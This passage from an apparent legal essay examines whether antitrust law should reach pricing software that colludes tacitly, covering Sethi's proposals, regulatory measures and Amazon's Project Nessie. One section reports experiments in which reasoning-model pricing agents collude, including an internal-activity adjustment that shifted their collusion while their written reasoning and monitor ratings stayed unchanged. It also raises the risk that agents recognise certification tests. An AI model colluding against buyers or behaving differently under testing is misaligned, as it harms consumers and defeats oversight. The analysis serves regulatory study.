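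Suppose the final chances were 30 per cent for independent behaviour, 30 for tacit collusion and 40 for an agreement. Edward Cheng has proposed that a civil plaintiff should win if her account is more probable than each alternative taken separately. The buyers would then win, even though the two lawful explanations, independent behaviour and tacit collusion, add up to 60 per cent. Antitrust courts avoid this result because they count both as independent action.

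## Whether the law should require proof of agreement at all

Buyers who sue with only the pricing software's behavior as evidence will usually lose, even if an expert proves that both pricing agents punish price cuts. Some scholars want courts to treat this behavior as an agreement, others want legislators to regulate the software directly, and others think the behavior should stay lawful.

### Treating the software as the agreement

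Sethi argues that the Sherman Act already covers agents that coordinate without communicating. On this view, tacit collusion is a joint restraint of trade, and courts tolerate it only because banning it would do more harm than good. Sellers often match prices innocently, so judges would punish some who had not colluded. Judges would also struggle to write a sensible order. The Martha's Vineyard stations argued to the First Circuit that they could not be expected to stop posting their prices, and the judges agreed.

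Sethi thinks software removes both obstacles. Experts can read or test a program's strategy, and a court can order the owner to replace the program without dictating prices or making the owner hide them from customers. Installing a program that punishes price cuts is therefore an avoidable act, and Sethi would treat that act as turning lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful tacit agreement.

One precedent for this is *United States v. Foley*, a 1979 case about estate agents in the Washington area. The host of a private dinner announced that he was raising his commission from 6 to 7 per cent and did not care what the others did. Several of them did the same, although nobody had exchanged promises, and an appeals court upheld their convictions. But the host spoke to his competitors, whereas shop A's owner tells shop B nothing by installing a program. The case fits William Page's theory, which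 requires some communication between rivals, better than it fits Sethi's.

Sethi also quotes the lawyer David Fisher, who asks whether courts could forbid competitors from sharing pricing software that manages a cartel for them, as they already forbid some exchanges of information. That would help the Atlantic City hotel guests more than the buyers of grinders, because the two shops selling grinders share no software or information.

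The Third Circuit's reasoning in *Flat Glass* is a serious obstacle to Sethi's argument. The court gave two reasons for tolerating tacit collusion: courts can't remedy it, and it may not be an "agreement" within the meaning of the Act. Being able to inspect the agents' software solves only the first problem. Sethi replies that Turner and Posner, who disagreed about almost everything else, both accepted that tacit collusion could count as joint action. Formulas such as "meeting of minds" also describe tacit collusion quite well. This reply is persuasive for two owners who each knowingly rely on the other's restraint, but much less so for two owners who installed learning agents and never thought about their rivals.

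Sethi would hold those owners liable too, because intent matters in antitrust only as a clue to a practice's economic effects. Companies already answer for what their employees do, and liability would encourage them to check their software. Courts would ask whether the software harms buyers without an offsetting benefit and whether an order could stop it.

Sethi's test replaces the test for an agreement implied in fact. In the barracks case, the Court looked for an understanding that the railroad and the army actually shared. Sethi's test is closer to one for an agreement implied in law, because it could find an agreement between two owners who had never heard of each other, as long as their programs punished price cuts.

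Sethi considers that distinction too formal for antitrust and relies on Supreme Court decisions that put economic substance first. In *Copperweld* (1984), for example, the Court held that a parent company can't conspire with its wholly owned subsidiary, even if their managers literally agree on prices. But that decision excluded some literal agreements because they weren't between independent competitors, and it did not allow courts to find an agreement where there was none.

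### Sethi's three tests

Sethi proposes a different test for each kind of software. For a fixed-rule program, experts would read the code and look for prices that depend on a rival's. For a learning agent, they would run a copy and force a price cut. If several sellers use software from the same vendor, experts would check whether the users' average price rises as more sellers adopt it, a test Sethi takes from Joseph Harrington.

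Experts reading the code would wrongly flag some competitive programs. In the grinder market, the most profitable price for a single round is 1.66 if the rival charges 1.92, and 1.47 if the rival charges 1.47. A program written to find that price would follow its rival's price up as well as down. But two such programs starting at 1.92 would cut to 1.66, then 1.55, then 1.51, and eventually reach the competitive price of 1.47. Sethi assumes that competitive sellers take the market price as given, which suits wheat farmers better than two shops with slightly different products. Experts would need to look for something narrower, such as a rule that gives up profit now because of how the rival will react later.

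A pricing rule that follows rivals may reveal little about its owner's plans, as one of Sethi's own examples shows. A bookseller on Amazon priced a biology textbook at 1.27059 times a competitor's price from the day before, while the competitor charged 0.99830 times the first seller's previous price. The price rose about 27 per cent with each round of repricing and eventually passed $23 million. Neither seller could have expected to profit from such a price.

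The adoption test can go wrong too. Suppose shop B's owner has been charging 1.30, which is too little, and shop A subscribes to software that finds the best price for the current round. Shop A will charge about 1.40. If shop B then subscribes to the same software, both will charge 1.47. The subscribers' average price has risen with adoption, but only to the competitive level, and the software has not coordinated anything. This contradicts Sethi's claim that the pattern appears "if and only if" the vendor is facilitating coordination. Comparing prices with the competitive benchmark would prevent this mistake. The test can't be used on two separately built agents, because they have no common vendor.

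Remedies for learning agents are also harder than Sethi suggests. Sethi proposes stopping an agent from using its rivals' past prices, while still allowing it to respond to "current or recent prices". But Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners responded to price cuts with only one round of memory. A stricter ban would remove that response but would not stop coupled learners, which need no memory to reach high prices. Sethi also proposes lowering an agent's reward whenever its strategy resembles reward and punishment, but somebody would have to define that resemblance precisely enough for a program to measure it.

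### Regulating the algorithm

In 2018 Harrington proposed that the law prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties. Investigators would look for those properties by reading the code, or by feeding it data and observing the resulting prices. He thought the features that promote collusion were quite distinct from those that make pricing more efficient.

Sethi borrows much of this, but Harrington's proposal doesn't require pretending that two owners agreed. Shop A's owner would be liable for the program she installed, even if she knew shop B only as a row of figures. A published list of prohibited properties would also partly answer Turner's worry about fairness, since owners could check their software in advance. But the list would be hard to write. A ban on programs that respond to a rival's price would cover too much, while a ban on programs that punish price cuts would miss a seller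 that supports high prices by drawing its own at random from a fixed distribution.

Michal Gal, in a 2019 article that Sethi quotes, would keep the requirement of an agreement but look for it in people's design choices. A programmer can intend to create coordination and an owner can intend to use the result, even though the algorithm itself can't intend anything. Gal would not find an agreement where software merely imitates what a human seller could lawfully do. She would look more closely if competitors knowingly chose similar algorithms when better ones were available. Buyers would still have to prove what the owners knew, and "better" is hard to define. In a case about health insurers that used the same software to decide what to pay doctors, the judge found this kind of evidence the plaintiffs' least convincing.

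A newer proposal would make sellers prove that an agent prices competitively before they use it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), by Matthew Riemer and colleagues, bases the case for certification on experiments in the grinder market. Two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model set prices for 300 rounds, starting close to the competitive price. The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times with different instructions:

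| Instruction or intervention | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit, with a warning that behaviour will be monitored | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and collude | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |
| Maximise profit, with the model's internal activity adjusted | 1.49 | 0.01 |

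Telling the agents to avoid collusion reduced the index but raised the price, so buyers and sellers both did worse. The same kind of instruction worked better with GPT-5.4. An owner's instructions are therefore a poor guide to what an agent will charge, whether or not they suggest an intent to collude.

The adjustment in the last row also changed how collusively the model priced without a matching change in how collusive its written reasoning appeared. Riemer and colleagues replayed earlier games to find the 50 moments that most increased later profits and the 50 that most reduced them. They used the difference in the model's internal activity between the two groups to push it towards competition or collusion as it reasoned. The collusion index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the direction and strength of the push. A copy of the model that was given the reasoning estimated the probability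 of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent at every setting. Ratings from a panel of seven models did not track the change in behaviour either.

Riemer and colleagues conclude that certifiers should test how agents behave and ignore what they write. They would keep the test markets secret, replace them often and test each agent against many kinds of rival. To pass, an agent would have to charge close to the competitive price. The agents that charged 2.07 would therefore fail, even though their index was low. A certificate would cover a fixed set of instructions and lapse if the owner changed them.

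An agent might recognise the test and behave differently in a real shop. The researchers suggest looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity, but they have not shown that this works. Certifiers may also blame one agent for another's strategy, for example if they test a no-regret learner against the lottery seller. They could find the mistake by testing the learner against many rivals, but they would then have to decide whether a seller should fail for responding sensibly to a rival's prices.

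Riemer and colleagues' proposal goes further than it needs to by having the law assume that anyone who uses such an agent intends to collude, unless testing shows otherwise. A licensing rule can require a test without that assumption, just as a car has to pass a safety inspection even if nobody suspects its owner of intending harm.

### Leaving it lawful

Others would leave the law unchanged for separately built agents. Sellers may lawfully use any public information to set their prices, and a program does the same thing faster. Ohlhausen's "guy named Bob" test counts against a vendor that pools competitors' secrets, but it favours the two grinder shops, because if Bob may read shop B's price tag and match it, so may a program. Similarly, no court would ban binoculars because two petrol station owners used them to read each other's signs and follow each other's prices.

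Sethi answers that binoculars only collect information, while a pricing program also contains a strategy that a court can examine. Riemer and colleagues object that the law tolerated tacit collusion because people found it difficult to sustain. In *Brooke Group*, the U.S. Supreme Court compared it to a minuet that is hard to compose and perform. Riemer and colleagues argue that the reason for tolerating tacit collusion disappears if software makes it easy.

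Researchers disagree about how easily AI agents can collude tacitly outside the laboratory. In 2017 and 2018, several economists and lawyers argued that collusion can't last without communication, because real sellers have different costs and uncertain demand, and new competitors may arrive at any time. Part of that scepticism is out of date, because language-model agents have since reached high prices within a few dozen rounds. But Keppo and colleagues found that differences between agents usually lowered prices, which supports the sceptics. The CMA, Britain's competition authority, sees no overall consensus among researchers.

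Riemer and colleagues reply that simple test markets probably understate the danger, because real markets have familiar rivals and predictable seasons that help sellers coordinate. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. They also argue that without simulations regulators would have nothing to rely on, because nobody knows the true demand in a real market. The German petrol study is a counterexample, because it compared the margins of real stations.

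The other worry is that a ban would deter useful software. The CMA points out that automated pricing can cut costs and make it easier for new businesses to enter a market. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim's study of American rental housing, which Sethi cites, found that software improved efficiency by making rents respond better to changes in demand. But where more landlords used it, rents were higher and more homes stood empty. Much of this software pooled landlords' data, so the study is weak evidence about agents that see only public prices. It better supports a narrow rule about what pricing software may do than a ban or a full exemption.

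### What authorities have done

Recent American measures mostly target shared software and data. The most direct way to deal with two separately built agents is a British power that doesn't depend on finding an agreement.

| Measure | Main target | Does it reach two separate agents using public prices? |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 325 | Shared pricing algorithms | Only if there is a conspiracy, though buyers can plead one more easily |
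| New York's law on rents | Landlords' software that combines their data | No |
| Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair methods of competition | Possibly, with evidence of an anticompetitive purpose |
| US Justice Department's approach to criminal cases | Agreements carried out through software | Only if people agreed |
| UK ban on anticompetitive agreements | Agreements and concerted practices | Only if there is one |
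| UK market investigations | Markets where competition works badly | Yes |

California's AB 325, in effect since January 2026, forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. To count as common, the algorithm must have at least two users and draw on competitors' data, which may be public. If the two grinder shops rented the same language model, a buyer could try to argue that they shared an algorithm, but would still have to prove conspiracy or coercion.

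The law's pleading rule is broader and covers every claim under California's main antitrust statute. A complaint must make a conspiracy plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to exclude independent action. The rule could help buyers of grinders get access to the owners' files. It doesn't change what they would have to prove at trial, and a court might still find that matching prices alone don't make a conspiracy plausible.

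New York's law, passed in 2025, applies only to housing. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from several landlords. RealPage sued to block the law. Sethi reports that the company argued the law could apply even to Microsoft Excel. The main prohibition would not cover two landlords whose separate programs read only public listings.

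The Federal Trade Commission has come closest to challenging an algorithm that one company built for itself. It alleges that Amazon's Project Nessie predicted whether other online shops would follow a price increase. Amazon raised its price when they seemed likely to, and the program reversed the increase if they did not. According to the commission, Nessie earned Amazon more than $1 billion between 2016 and 2018, and Amazon switched it off when regulators were paying closer attention.

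In September 2024 a federal judge in Seattle let this claim against Amazon proceed under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which doesn't require an agreement. The judge relied on allegations that Amazon had an anticompetitive purpose. In 1984 an appeals court had called for evidence of this kind, to keep Section 5 from outlawing ordinary interdependence. If a shop owner only told a learning agent to maximise profit, the commission would have little evidence of such a purpose. Only the commission can enforce Section 5, so buyers can't bring these cases.

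The Justice Department has concentrated on agreements between people. *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech given on 14 May 2026 by Daniel Glad, the department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, centered on whether competitors had formed the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, meaning an agreement among themselves. Glad argued that a language model could be the hub if rivals fed it confidential data knowing that the data would shape the prices it recommended to the others. As an example of a case without a rim, he cited the Atlantic City hotel case, which had been dismissed. The Third Circuit revived the case eleven weeks after his speech.

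Glad asked what changes when a conspirator sends an AI agent to coordinate with other people's agents, and answered that intent depends on whether someone knowingly used a system "to do what you could not lawfully do directly". He did not discuss separate agents that see only public prices. The owner of shop A may lawfully watch shop B and match its prices herself, so this test gives prosecutors no reason to charge her for letting a program do it. The law firm DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026), a note on the speech, tells clients that the legal framework hasn't changed. It also advises them to check their software's prices often, because poor design may cause simple programs' prices to drift upwards.

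In Britain, the ban on anticompetitive agreements has much the same limit, since it requires an agreement or a concerted practice. But the CMA can investigate a whole market and remedy coordination there without establishing whether the businesses reached an understanding. It could, in principle, order both grinder shops to change their software even if neither owner had known about the other's software. The remedies from such an investigation address future conduct, so the owners would not be fined for something they had no reason to think unlawful.

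In the meantime, the CMA advises businesses that use a language model to set prices to consider explicitly instructing it not to collude. Riemer and colleagues' results are a good reason to test such an instruction before relying on it.
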